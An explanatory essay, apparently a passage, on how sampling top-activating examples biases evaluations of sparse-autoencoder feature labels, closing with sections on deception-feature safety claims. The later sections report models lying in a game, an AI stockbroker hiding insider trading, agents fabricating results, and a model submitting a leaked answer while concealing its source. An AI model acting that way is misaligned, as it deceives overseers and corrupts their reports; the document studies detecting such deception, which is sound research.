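Top-and-random sampling is popular because the alternatives are expensive. If a feature is active on 0.01% of passages, a purely random sample would need about 50,000 passages to include five activating ones. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for the cheaper form of simulation with Llama 70B, scoring that many would cost about $18 per feature, or $1.8 million for 100,000 features. Scoring ten passages per feature would cost about $360 for all 100,000 features. Detection and fuzzing are at least five times cheaper than simulation for the same number of passages, but scoring 50,000 passages per feature would still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Predictive value is popular in studies with human raters for a similar reason, since the raters only have to read passages that activate the component.

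There is also some evidence that scores requiring little compute measure something useful. According to Zhang and Wang, the OpenAI team found simulation to be a reasonable substitute for a test requiring more compute, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured the effect on GPT-2 XL's output. Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the raters judged how well each label fitted individual texts, so their ratings can't show whether many other texts with the same concept leave the feature inactive.

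The best argument for top-and-random sampling is that researchers often want to compare two labelling methods rather than verify a single label. Over thousands of features, random errors largely cancel out, and even rare failures can affect the average. Suppose one method tends to produce labels like "legal documents", which fit 5% of the corpus. A sample of five random excerpts will expose the mistake 23% of the time. If each exposure lowers the score from 1 to 0.82, as in the "2001" example, the method's average score falls by about 0.04, which a large study could detect. For a mistake like "2001", which affects one excerpt in a thousand, the average falls by only about 0.001, and the two methods would look equally good.

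A fair comparison also needs the same corpus, passages and language models for both methods. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did. On Pythia-160M, the largest difference between two SAE designs was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

Averages are of little use to someone who wants to rely on one feature and needs to know whether its label is accurate. In the GPT-2 XL audit, a simulation score above 0.8 gave almost no indication of which labels were accurate.

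## Sampling designs that avoid or correct the bias

To label one component accurately, someone can start by changing which inputs the labeller reads. The options range from choosing different examples, which takes almost no extra work, to running experiments that change the activation itself.

### Examples from the whole activation range

The pipeline has already recorded every activation, so drawing examples from the whole range takes almost no extra work. A researcher can sort the activating inputs by strength, divide them into ten equal groups, and sample the same number from each. Because the groups are the same size, the share of the sample that fits a label is an unbiased estimate of the label's predictive value over all activating inputs. A simple random sample of the activating inputs estimates the same quantity, usually a little less precisely. Neither sample includes inactive inputs,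 so neither can reveal low sensitivity.

Paulo and colleagues compared these designs on more than 500 features. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels from a feature's strongest examples, from random activating examples, or from equal numbers of examples in each activation decile. The researchers then scored the labels on non-activating passages and on activating passages from every decile, using fuzzing, detection and an embedding score. The embedding score measures how well the similarity between a label and a passage separates activating from non-activating passages. Guessing gives about 0.5 on all three scores.

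| Examples the labeller saw | Fuzzing (median) | Detection (median) | Embedding (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The improvement on fuzzing and detection is about as large as the improvement from showing the labeller 40 examples instead of 10. Labels from the strongest examples did best on the embedding score.

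These medians hide large differences between the labels for individual features, in both directions. Llama used the top examples of one feature to write a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The feature is also active on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. The label written from examples across the whole range included these, and it scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower label. For another feature, the top examples led to a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both. Examples from the whole range apparently confused Llama, which wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and possession that scored 0.57 and 0.54.

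One compromise is to mix the strongest examples with random ones. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled features of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model, by giving GPT-5.5 each feature's five strongest contexts and five random ones from the rest of its activations. They had found that the top contexts were often very similar, which led to labels about their literal wording instead of the feature's more general function. They also let GPT-5.5 answer "Uninterpretable", which is better than forcing a label when the examples have no clear pattern. Five random contexts can still miss a second pattern, since if a tenth of a feature's activations follow it, there is only a 41% chance that at least one of the five will show it.

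### Weighting by the chance of selection

A researcher can read a disproportionate number of strong activations and still describe the whole corpus correctly, provided that every input had a known chance of selection. Let y_i be 1 if input i shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let π_i be the probability that the design selects input i. The inverse-probability estimate of how many inputs in the corpus show the concept is

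Σ y_i / π_i

where the sum covers only the inputs in the sample. An input that had a 1% chance of selection therefore stands for 100 inputs. The estimate is right on average, because input i enters the sum with probability π_i and then adds y_i / π_i, which averages out to y_i.

The invented component with activation 3C + 2S, which adds 3 for text about weapons and 2 for headline style, shows the effect. Suppose a researcher reads 50 random passages at each of its four activation levels (0, 2, 3 and 5).

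| Activation | Passages in the corpus | Chance of selection | Passages that each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9,900 | 1 in 198 | 198 |
| 2 | 9,900 | 1 in 198 | 198 |
| 0 | 980,100 | 1 in 19,602 | 19,602 |

Half of the 100 sampled passages with an activation of 3 or more are headlines about weapons, so without weights the label "headlines about weapons" seems to have a predictive value of 50%. With weights, the 50 headlines represent 100 passages and the other 50 passages represent 9,900, which gives the correct figure of 1%.

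Weighting passages by the inverse of their selection probability can't correct the bias in a sample that contains only the top k. If k is 20, the top 20 passages each had a selection probability of one and represent only themselves, so nothing in the sample represents the rest, which had a probability of zero. If all 20 are bankruptcy filings, the weighted estimate is 20 for "bankruptcy filings" and 20 for "legal documents", however many other legal documents the corpus contains. Adding a small random sample of the remaining passages gives every passage some chance of selection, which increasing k doesn't do until it covers the whole corpus.

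However, very large weights make estimates unreliable. Suppose the component sometimes missed text about weapons, and the researcher found one such passage among the 50 inactive ones. That passage would add 19,602 to the estimated number of passages about weapons, and the estimated sensitivity of the label "weapons" would fall from 100% to 34%. Finding one in 50 is compatible with anything from about 1,000 to about 100,000 missed passages.

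Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced this problem by using a cheap model to decide which inputs deserve attention. They wanted the correlation between a label and a neuron's activation over a whole image collection. This is the average of a_i c_i, where a_i is the activation on image i and c_i is the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Human raters had to judge c_i. The researchers first guessed it with SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, then sampled images with probability

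q_i ∝ |a_i ĉ_i + 0.001|

where ĉ_i is the rescaled guess. To correct for the unequal sampling, they multiplied each a_i c_i by p_i / q_i, where p_i is the probability under uniform sampling. They added 0.001 to keep the sampling probabilities above zero.

This method needed about a thirtieth as many ratings as uniform sampling to reach a similar error. Sampling by the square of the activation, without SigLIP, was less efficient but still much better than uniform sampling. Oversampling strong activations therefore does no harm if the researcher also samples the rest of the range and corrects for the imbalance.

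Raters in this study also made mistakes about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, a single rater would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined several ratings with Bayes' rule. If a concept has a prior probability of 1%, two votes out of three in its favour raise the probability to only 6%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three out of three raise it to 75%. Combining ratings this way cut the number needed by another factor of five, bringing the total cost down from roughly $600 per label to $4.

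The method can evaluate a proposed label but cannot supply a better one. If SigLIP misses the concept in some images, the estimate remains roughly right on average but becomes noisier, because those images rarely enter the sample and have large weights when they do.

### Case-control sampling

Epidemiologists who study a rare disease often select people by outcome deliberately, but they include both outcomes. They compare people who have the disease (cases) with people who don't (controls), and look for differences in what each group was exposed to. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) recommends the same approach for wars. In its data on pairs of countries since the Second World War, only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were at war. A researcher could collect every war and a small random sample of peaceful pairs, and save as much as 99% of the variable costs of data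 collection.

The odds ratio explains why it works. Using the four cells from the table that defined predictive value and sensitivity, a and b are the active inputs with and without the concept, and c and d are the inactive ones. The odds of activation are a/c with the concept and b/d without it, so the odds ratio is ad / bc. If the researcher keeps a fraction s₁ of the active inputs and s₀ of the inactive ones, the ratio becomes

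(s₁a × s₀d) / (s₁b × s₀c) = ad / bc

The sampling fractions cancel. A researcher who keeps no inactive inputs has s₀ = 0, and the left-hand side becomes 0/0.

Suppose a component is active on 1,000 of a million passages, and the researcher reads all 1,000 plus one in 500 of the rest. The sample column shows the expected numbers.

| | Corpus | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Active, with the concept | 800 | 800 |
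| Active, without the concept | 200 | 200 |
| Inactive, with the concept | 3,000 | 6 |
| Inactive, without the concept | 996,000 | 1,992 |
| Odds ratio | 1,328 | 1,328 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 21% | 99% |

The odds ratio and the predictive value are correct, but the uncorrected sensitivity is badly wrong. An odds ratio of 1,328 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the component misses 79% of the passages that show the concept.

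Logistic regression handles the correction and allows for several explanatory variables at once. With one variable x, it models the probability of activation as

P(active | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

If the model is right, case-control sampling doesn't bias the slope β₁ in large samples, because the slope is the logarithm of an odds ratio. It changes only the intercept β₀. King and Zeng give the correction

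corrected β₀ = estimated β₀ − ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the share of active inputs in the corpus and ȳ is their share in the sample. In the example, the term in square brackets is 500 and its logarithm is 6.21. The estimated intercept is −2.30, so the corrected one is −8.51. The slope is 7.19. For passages with the concept, the sum of slope and intercept is now −1.32, which gives a probability of 21%, the true sensitivity.

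Researchers who study components can find τ by counting, whereas political scientists may have to estimate it. They can also use inverse-probability weighting, giving each active input a weight of τ/ȳ and each inactive one a weight of (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). According to King and Zeng, weighting is less efficient if the regression model is right but can be more accurate in large samples if the model is wrong. They advise against collecting more than about two to five times as many controls as cases, because each further control adds little. Researchers can start with equal numbers and add controls until the confidence intervals are narrow enough.

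The method requires either all the cases or a random sample of them. A top-20 set meets this requirement only if the outcome is defined as "among the top 20". The analysis would then explain what puts a passage in the top 20, but it might not help explain activation in general.

Cases and controls must also come from the same population. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of all Americans, because the patients also differ in how likely they are to seek medical care. Taking the active passages from chat logs and the inactive ones from web text would cause the same problem.

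*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) comes close to a case-control design. For each feature of a model trained on proteins, the researchers take up to 500 of the proteins that activate it most. They divide the residues (the units that make up a protein) into strongly active, weakly active and inactive ones, and treat the weakly active ones as hard negatives. Comparing these groups can show where in a protein the feature is active, but not what distinguishes these proteins from others, because even the inactive residues come from proteins that activate the feature.

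Case-control sampling also gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity when the concept is rare among inactive inputs. In the example, the estimate depends on six inactive passages that contain the concept. By chance, the researcher could easily have found as few as two or as many as 11, which would have put the estimate at 44% or 13%, respectively.

### Starting from the concept

A researcher who collects 100 passages that show the concept, without looking at their activations, should find that about 21 activate the component, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. This is more precise than the case-control estimate and requires reading far fewer passages. Selecting on the explanatory variable does not bias this estimate, as the comparison with truncated samples showed. Another 100 passages without the concept give a rough upper limit on how often the component is active without it.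 However, predictive value calculated from this sample will be wrong, because the researcher has decided how common the concept is in it.

In *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer tested how much case selection matters when a researcher compares only two cases. They simulated an outcome y that depends on a cause x, another cause z and random noise, then chose two cases from 100 by various rules. They estimated the effect of x, which was truly 1, by dividing the difference in y between the two cases by the difference in x.

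| How the researcher chooses the two cases | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Largest difference in y | 12.8 |
| Largest difference in x | 0.41 |
| Large difference in x, small difference in z | 0.36 |
| Large differences in x and y, small difference in z | 1.56 |

Choosing on y does badly because two cases with very different outcomes may have almost the same x, and dividing by the tiny difference in x produces a huge estimate. The figure of 12.8 is unstable, since a second simulation with the same settings gave 7.2. But the order of the rules is clear, and adding information about y made an otherwise good rule worse. Plümper and colleagues also found that errors roughly doubled for the better rules when the outcome was only yes or no, which is a reason to record how active a component is, not just whether it is active.

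The best simple rule, a large difference in x and a small one in z, describes what linguists call a minimal pair, two texts that differ in only one respect. A plain passage about weapons was enough to distinguish the two weapons components that had identical top-100 sets. A set of four texts (a headline and a plain sentence about weapons, and a headline and a plain sentence about gardening) also shows whether subject and style have separate effects that add up, as in the first component, or must occur together, as in the second. Real texts vary in many other ways, so several such sets would be necessary.

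*SAEExplainer* has a language model read a label and write some texts that should activate the feature strongly and others that should activate it weakly. It takes the highest activation in each text, averages these within each group, and subtracts the low-activation group's average from the high-activation group's. A large gap is meant to show that the label is specific, but the gap depends on which low-activation texts the language model writes. If those texts were recipes, the label "headlines about weapons" would get a gap of 5 for the component 3C + 2S, while the more accurate label "weapons" would get 3 if its high-activation texts were ordinary prose. If the low-activation texts were plain text about weapons, the gap for "headlines about weapons" would fall to 2.

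*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) used contrasting texts on a larger scale to compare whole SAEs. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, each pair presenting one subject in two very different ways. For each pair, the researchers calculated every feature's average activation on both stories and recorded the largest difference after rescaling. They combined this with a measure of how far activations on the subject departed from the average over all subjects. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with SAEBench, an existing benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Subtracting a penalty for less sparse SAEs raised the correlation to 0.71, but the researchers had chosen the size of the penalty to maximise it.

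These stories are not strict minimal pairs, because they can differ in many ways at once. Taking the largest difference among thousands of features also selects on the outcome, since one feature may differ a lot by chance. This may be acceptable for Gulko and colleagues' goal of ranking SAEs with little compute, but it would be a poor way to verify what a particular feature represents.

The main limitation of starting from a concept is that researchers can test only the concepts they think of. If a component responds to the format of a court case number, a researcher who tests bankruptcy, debt and legal vocabulary may find moderate effects for all three and never discover the real cause. Texts written for a test can also lack features of real documents, such as case numbers.

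### Changing the activation

Researchers can also set the activation themselves and observe what happens to the output. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, did this for SAE features of two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. These models represent an image as a grid of patches, each with its own list of numbers h. If a feature has activation z and decoder direction w on a patch, they replace h with

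h + (γ − 1)zw

The feature is multiplied by γ, so 0 removes it and 2 doubles it. A separate decoder then turns the altered representation back into an image, so a viewer can see what changed. For one feature, the images that activated it most and least suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented tail position or flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white, which supported the colour explanation.

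In a test of this evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, used it to judge which of two new images activated the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test used 1,000 features and 5,000 image pairs for each of eight combinations of image model and photograph collection. In a smaller test with 200 features, GPT-5.6 Terra had only a one-sentence label written from the same evidence.

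| Evidence | Birds, DINOv3 | Average of all eight combinations | Written label only (birds, DINOv3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| Top images and interventions | 68.2% | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| Top images, bottom images and interventions | 74.8% | 72.7% | 67.1% |

Adding the images with the lowest activations raised average accuracy by 5 points. Adding interventions to the top images raised it by less than 1 point, and adding them to the top and bottom images raised it by 1 point. For written labels, interventions made no difference once the labeller had seen the bottom images. At least on this test, showing negative cases was therefore far more effective than adding interventions, which take more effort.

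In simulations by Plümper and colleagues, choosing two cases with very different outcomes worked badly for estimating the size of an effect. That doesn't conflict with the result here, because GPT-5.6 Terra used the contrast to guess what the feature might respond to, and the guess was then tested on new images.

In each pair in the test, one image has an activation above the 85th percentile and the other has less than 15% of that activation, so an explanation could do well without describing the middle of the range. The interventions also start from top images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a similar limitation because it measures the effect of removing a feature only on the 50 patches that activate it most. The results can show that the feature matters on those patches, but not what it contributes elsewhere.

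An intervention also doesn't always change what the researcher intended. When Gu and colleagues passed the altered pictures back through the image model, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time. Some of the visible changes may therefore come from the decoder or from other features.

Interventions are most useful for features whose main role is to influence the output. Paulo and colleagues increased a feature's activation in Gemma 2 9B, gave Llama 3.1 8B the next words that became more probable, and had it describe what the feature promotes. They divided the activation range into fifths and drew prompts from each, rather than relying on the top examples. They scored each label by how much more predictable it became for Llama when given text that Gemma had generated with the intervention.

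Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so some features that seem uninterpretable from their inputs have a simple effect on the output. The researchers compared interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one can make the model repeat the same words regardless of what the feature represents. Even a good label for a feature's effect on the output does not specify which inputs activate the feature.

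Zhuo and colleagues use an approximation that needs less computation. They multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights to find the ten words the feature most directly promotes and the ten it most suppresses, without running any text through the model. This ignores the feature's effects on later layers, so it works best near the end of the network.

### Suggesting a label and testing it

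Plümper and colleagues limit their advice to studies that test a causal claim, not research meant to generate ideas. Top examples are likewise useful for generating ideas about what a feature represents. A random sample of 20 passages would probably contain none that activate a sparse feature, while the top 20 often make its pattern obvious. For the food feature, top examples even led to a much better label than examples from the whole range did.

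A reader can't test a label on the same passages that suggested it. Suppose the reader can recognise 1,000 unrelated traits, each of which occurs in half of all passages. Ten passages then have a 62% chance of sharing at least one of these traits by accident. Once the reader has named a trait, the chance that ten new passages will all have it by accident is less than 0.1%. The new passages are much better evidence because the reader had no opportunity to fit the label to them.

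New passages used to test a label need to come from different parts of the activation range. Passages from the top alone would confirm only that the label describes strong activations. To test the label "bankruptcy filings", a researcher could take activating passages from every decile, filings chosen without regard to activation, and near misses such as contract disputes. Comparing a few filings with and without their case numbers would test the most obvious alternative, that the component responds to case numbers. The researcher should write down the expected activations before measuring them, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a passage that contradicts the label was not a bankruptcy filing.

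If the label fails, a researcher may use the new passages to find a better one, but those passages can't then serve as an independent test of the revised label. AI agents that repeatedly propose and revise labels, as in *SAGE*, can use up many test passages this way. The final label needs to be tested on passages that neither the agent nor the researcher has used before.

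## Safety claims that rest on top examples

AI developers now use labelled features when they assess whether a model is safe. Suppose a feature is labelled "deception" because the 20 inputs that activate it most all describe someone deceiving someone else. People could draw at least four conclusions from that label, and they would need different evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What top examples contribute |
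|---|---|---|
| The model has a component that is active on deceptive text | Predictive value | Direct evidence, but only about strong activations |
| The component was inactive, so the model was not deceiving anyone | Sensitivity on the model's own deception | None |
| Suppressing the component makes the model honest | An intervention, with controls | A suggestion of which component to try |
| The model has no dangerous component, because we found none | Coverage of the whole model | None about components nobody has found |

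Even the claim about deceptive text is ambiguous, because "deceptive text" could mean text that describes deception or text whose author is deceiving the reader. Top examples drawn from web pages and books mostly describe deception.

### The safety features of Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet for backdoors in code, sycophantic praise, biological weapons, secrecy and "treacherous turns", among others. They illustrated each feature with excerpts from the 20 inputs that activated it most strongly. For treacherous turns, one excerpt is about an online platform that brings in advertisements once it dominates its market, and another is about a prosecutor who might go back on a promise. Several excerpts for the "biding time" feature come from stories of revenge. The sparse autoencoder's training data contained no conversations between a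 user and an AI assistant.

The researchers also ran steering experiments. When they held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. This is evidence that the feature can cause lying, but it doesn't show that the feature is active when the model lies without steering. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) later described the steering checks in this work as qualitative.

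One case study started from the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it cannot do this. Among the features active just before this reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set this feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. They would not have predicted that this feature mattered, and someone searching the labels for "deception" would probably have missed it.

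Templeton and colleagues cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and wrote that they had shown only that the features were plausibly useful for safety. They thought the more interesting question was when the features are active.

### A game that rewards lying

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features labeled as related to deception are active when a model lies. The study adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which a few players secretly belong to a Fascist team and the rest are Liberals. The prompt tells the model that it is the Fascist Leader and gives it an invented record of the first five rounds. In round six the model is a candidate for president, and its team wins the game if it is elected. Two other players ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches,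 but also state that nobody can check and that the new president can pardon offenders.

All 38 tested models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the rates for individual models are rough. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials. The results didn't depend on the political theme, since all six models that played a version with snails and slugs also lied at least once. But when the teams were called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted to being a Liar.

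The evidence about features comes from far fewer models. For Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the automatic labels of a published set of SAE features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". They then recorded whether the matching features were active while the model lied.

| Feature | Automatic label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly inactive |
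| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly inactive |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

The four inactive features also didn't activate on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which an AI stockbroker hid its use of inside information from its managers. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't give exact rates. They also don't compare the lies with honest speeches in the same game. The prompt is full of secret roles and hidden loyalties, so feature 5665 might be just as active when the model tells the truth.

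### Steering more than 100 features

For Llama 3.3 70B, DeLeeuw and colleagues picked more than 100 features by hand, mostly with labels about deception, concealment or identity. They set each one to its minimum or maximum while the model played the leader of the slugs, and the model kept claiming to be a snail. The steering tool did work for ordinary topics. For example, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

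There were a few exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the model's output became much less coherent.
- Turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Turning up a feature for people falling for deception or trickery made the model lie in response to prompts that didn't otherwise lead to lies.

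With so many features and so few trials, one or two striking results could easily be due to chance, so the researchers would need to repeat them on new prompts. If the confessions are real effects, they are a problem for selecting features by label, because someone trying to make a model honest would be unlikely to start with features labeled as articles and linking words.

There are several possible reasons the lies didn't stop. The labels may be wrong, or the SAE may have no feature for this kind of lying. Or the model may have several ways to produce the same lie, so suppressing one feature makes little difference. DeLeeuw and colleagues add that lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that removing it breaks the model's play, which would fit the incoherent answers. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that suppressing a feature labelled "deception" makes a model honest,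 but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

### A signal without labels

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts based on the stockbroker experiment and sorted Llama's responses by whether it made the illegal trade, found the trade but did not execute it, or did neither, which they called refusal. They averaged each SAE feature's activation separately for the illegal trades and the refusals, and ranked about 65,000 features by the difference. In plots of the activations, the two groups formed separate clusters.

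This contrast is between trading and refusing, which is different from a contrast between lying and being honest. The four features listed as most discriminating in the smaller of two Llama models are about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. Responses that carry out a trade would naturally activate such features more than refusals would, whether or not they deceive anyone.

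Taking the largest differences selects on the outcome, as in CE-Bench. If none of 65,000 independent features really differed between the groups, the largest difference would still typically be more than four standard errors from zero. The separate clusters are better evidence because they don't depend on choosing the top features. A stronger test would use the features to classify new responses, preferably ones in which the model trades and then admits or hides it.

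### How much the small samples matter

DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. They had no budget for computing, lost some records when a hosting service closed, and used compressed versions of some models. They also instructed the model to play ruthlessly to win, so its lies aren't spontaneous. One could argue that a bluff in a game is acting, and that a good deception feature should not activate on it.

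The small samples are less of a problem, though, for testing the claim that an inactive feature rules out deception. If a feature had a sensitivity of 95% and the model told only five lies, the chance of the feature missing three or more would be about 0.1%. A few misses are therefore enough to reject high sensitivity, at least for lies of this kind, but establishing it takes many more cases.

### Text about deception and a model that deceives

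A feature can have a high predictive value on web text and still miss a model's lies, because a lie rarely mentions deception.

| | The model is deceiving someone | The model is not deceiving anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **The text mentions deception** | An agent writes in its notes that it should avoid suspicion | The model summarises a fraud trial |
| **The text doesn't mention deception** | The leader of the slugs says "I am a snail" | The model gives a correct recipe |

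A feature that responds to descriptions of deception would be active in the top row. Used as a lie detector, it would raise a false alarm over the fraud trial and miss the slug's lie. "I am a snail" is true when a snail says it. Here it is a lie because it conflicts with the role the prompt gives the model, so the words alone can't reveal it.

Templeton and colleagues see reason for optimism in features that respond both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it. The feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, is active on articles about them and on insecure code. If deception features behaved the same way, top examples from books might be a fair guide to a model's own lies. But this generalisation would be harder for deception, because the slug's lie isn't visible in the sentence the way a flaw is visible in insecure code.

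A researcher could check this directly in the game by changing only the model's role, making it a snail in one version and the leader of the slugs in the other, and having it say "I am a snail" in both. A feature that tracks lying should be much more active in the second version. One that tracks secrecy, elections or suspicion as topics should be about equally active in both. The word "slug" would still appear as the model's role in only one version, so it would help to repeat the test with the teams swapped.

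### Choosing features by contrast

Researchers can avoid labels by comparing the model's activations on honest and deceptive cases. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked the models to judge factual statements as true or false, with instructions to be honest, instructions to be deceptive, or no instruction about honesty. They then picked the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the honest and deceptive instructions.

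Some of these features were almost binary, activating strongly under one instruction and little under the other. Overall, honest and neutral instructions activated similar SAE features, while the deceptive instruction changed them sharply, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama.

However, the deceptive prompt contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", so the features may respond to the instruction rather than to the lie. Many of the "deceptive" cases also contained no lie. On one set of statements, Gemma answered 81% correctly under the neutral prompt and 44% under the deceptive one. If it had reversed every answer, it would have got only 19% right. If it was equally likely to reverse correct and incorrect answers, it left about 40% of them unreversed. Long and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the features changes the answers.

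Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied unprompted deception in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*. They gave an agent based on Qwen3-14B tasks it couldn't complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Sometimes the agent reported the problem, and sometimes it invented a result. They trained a detector on the model's ordinary activations from 750 honest and 750 deceptive runs, using only activations from before the step where the agent first revealed which it would do.

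The performance measure was AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50%. On 500 new runs, the detector reached 89%, and a version that ignored the last seven steps before the decision did about as well. AUROC was close to 50% at the very start of a run and rose to 80% after ten steps.

The detector flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive runs, a sensitivity of 86%, and 48 of the 250 honest ones. Li and colleagues then steered the flagged runs using the average difference between honest and deceptive activations.

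| Flagged runs | Number | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Originally honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Steering reduced the share of deceptive runs from 50% to 27%, though it also turned 13 honest runs deceptive. The reduction is much stronger support for a claim about making a model honest than anything in the Secret Agenda study. The test runs came from the same five kinds of task as the training runs and from a single model, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on other kinds of deception.

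Contrasts need enough cases to work. Templeton and colleagues also built directions by subtraction from the few prompts they had used to find features, and most of these directions failed to steer Claude 3 Sonnet. They couldn't interpret the directions from their top examples either, but that matters less, because a direction could separate honest from deceptive responses even if its top inputs showed no clear pattern.

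### SAE features against ordinary activations

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared the two kinds of input. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state, on 1,000 examples from a dataset of honest and deceptive chat responses. One version read the ordinary activations of one layer of Gemma 2 27B, and the other read 131,072 SAE features from that layer. The researchers tested both versions on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of a simple linear probe, where 0.5 is chance.

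| Kind of lie in the test | Ordinary activations | SAE features | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

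Probes on SAE features did about as well as probes on ordinary activations, or slightly worse. This suggests that the SAE keeps most of the information about lying that a probe can find. The features in the Secret Agenda study may therefore have stayed inactive more because they were chosen by label than because of a general limitation of SAEs, although that study used different lies.

The last column shows the score of a probe trained on half of the test set, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. (These figures are for ordinary activations, and those for SAE features were within 0.03.) The model's activations clearly contain information about each kind of lie, but a probe trained on one kind often can't detect another. A score of 0.35 is worse than guessing, because the probe usually rated the false denials as more honest than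 the honest answers. For another model, Mistral Small 3.1, this score was 0.13.

Sensitivity therefore has to refer to a particular kind of deception. A probe that detects false claims of being human could be useless, or even misleading, on a model that hides what it knows about dangerous subjects.

### An inactive feature in a system card

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses labelled features to interpret several episodes of bad behaviour by earlier versions of the model.

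In one episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model then submitted the leaked number without disclosing its source, and widened the margin of error to make the answer look less suspicious. According to the card, no concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental".

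This inference depends on how often such features are active when a model does something like this on purpose. That rate matters even if an accident and a deliberate search were equally likely to begin with and the features are never active during an accident.

| Chance that at least one concerning feature is active during a deliberate search | Probability of an accident if none is active |
|---|---|
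| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% |

The card's figures show the features active in an episode, along with their top-activating examples and the output words they most affect. Neither the examples nor the output words give a feature's sensitivity. Anthropic does have some relevant evidence from the same transcript, where features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, and the verbalizer's descriptions of the cover-up agreed with the features.

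That evidence is weaker than it looks for the earlier step. During the cover-up, the model reasoned openly about not seeming suspicious, so a feature that only responds to text about suspicion would also have been active. A deliberate search might involve no such reasoning. To test the inference, Anthropic would need transcripts in which a model is known to have deliberately searched for forbidden answers without writing about it.

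### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

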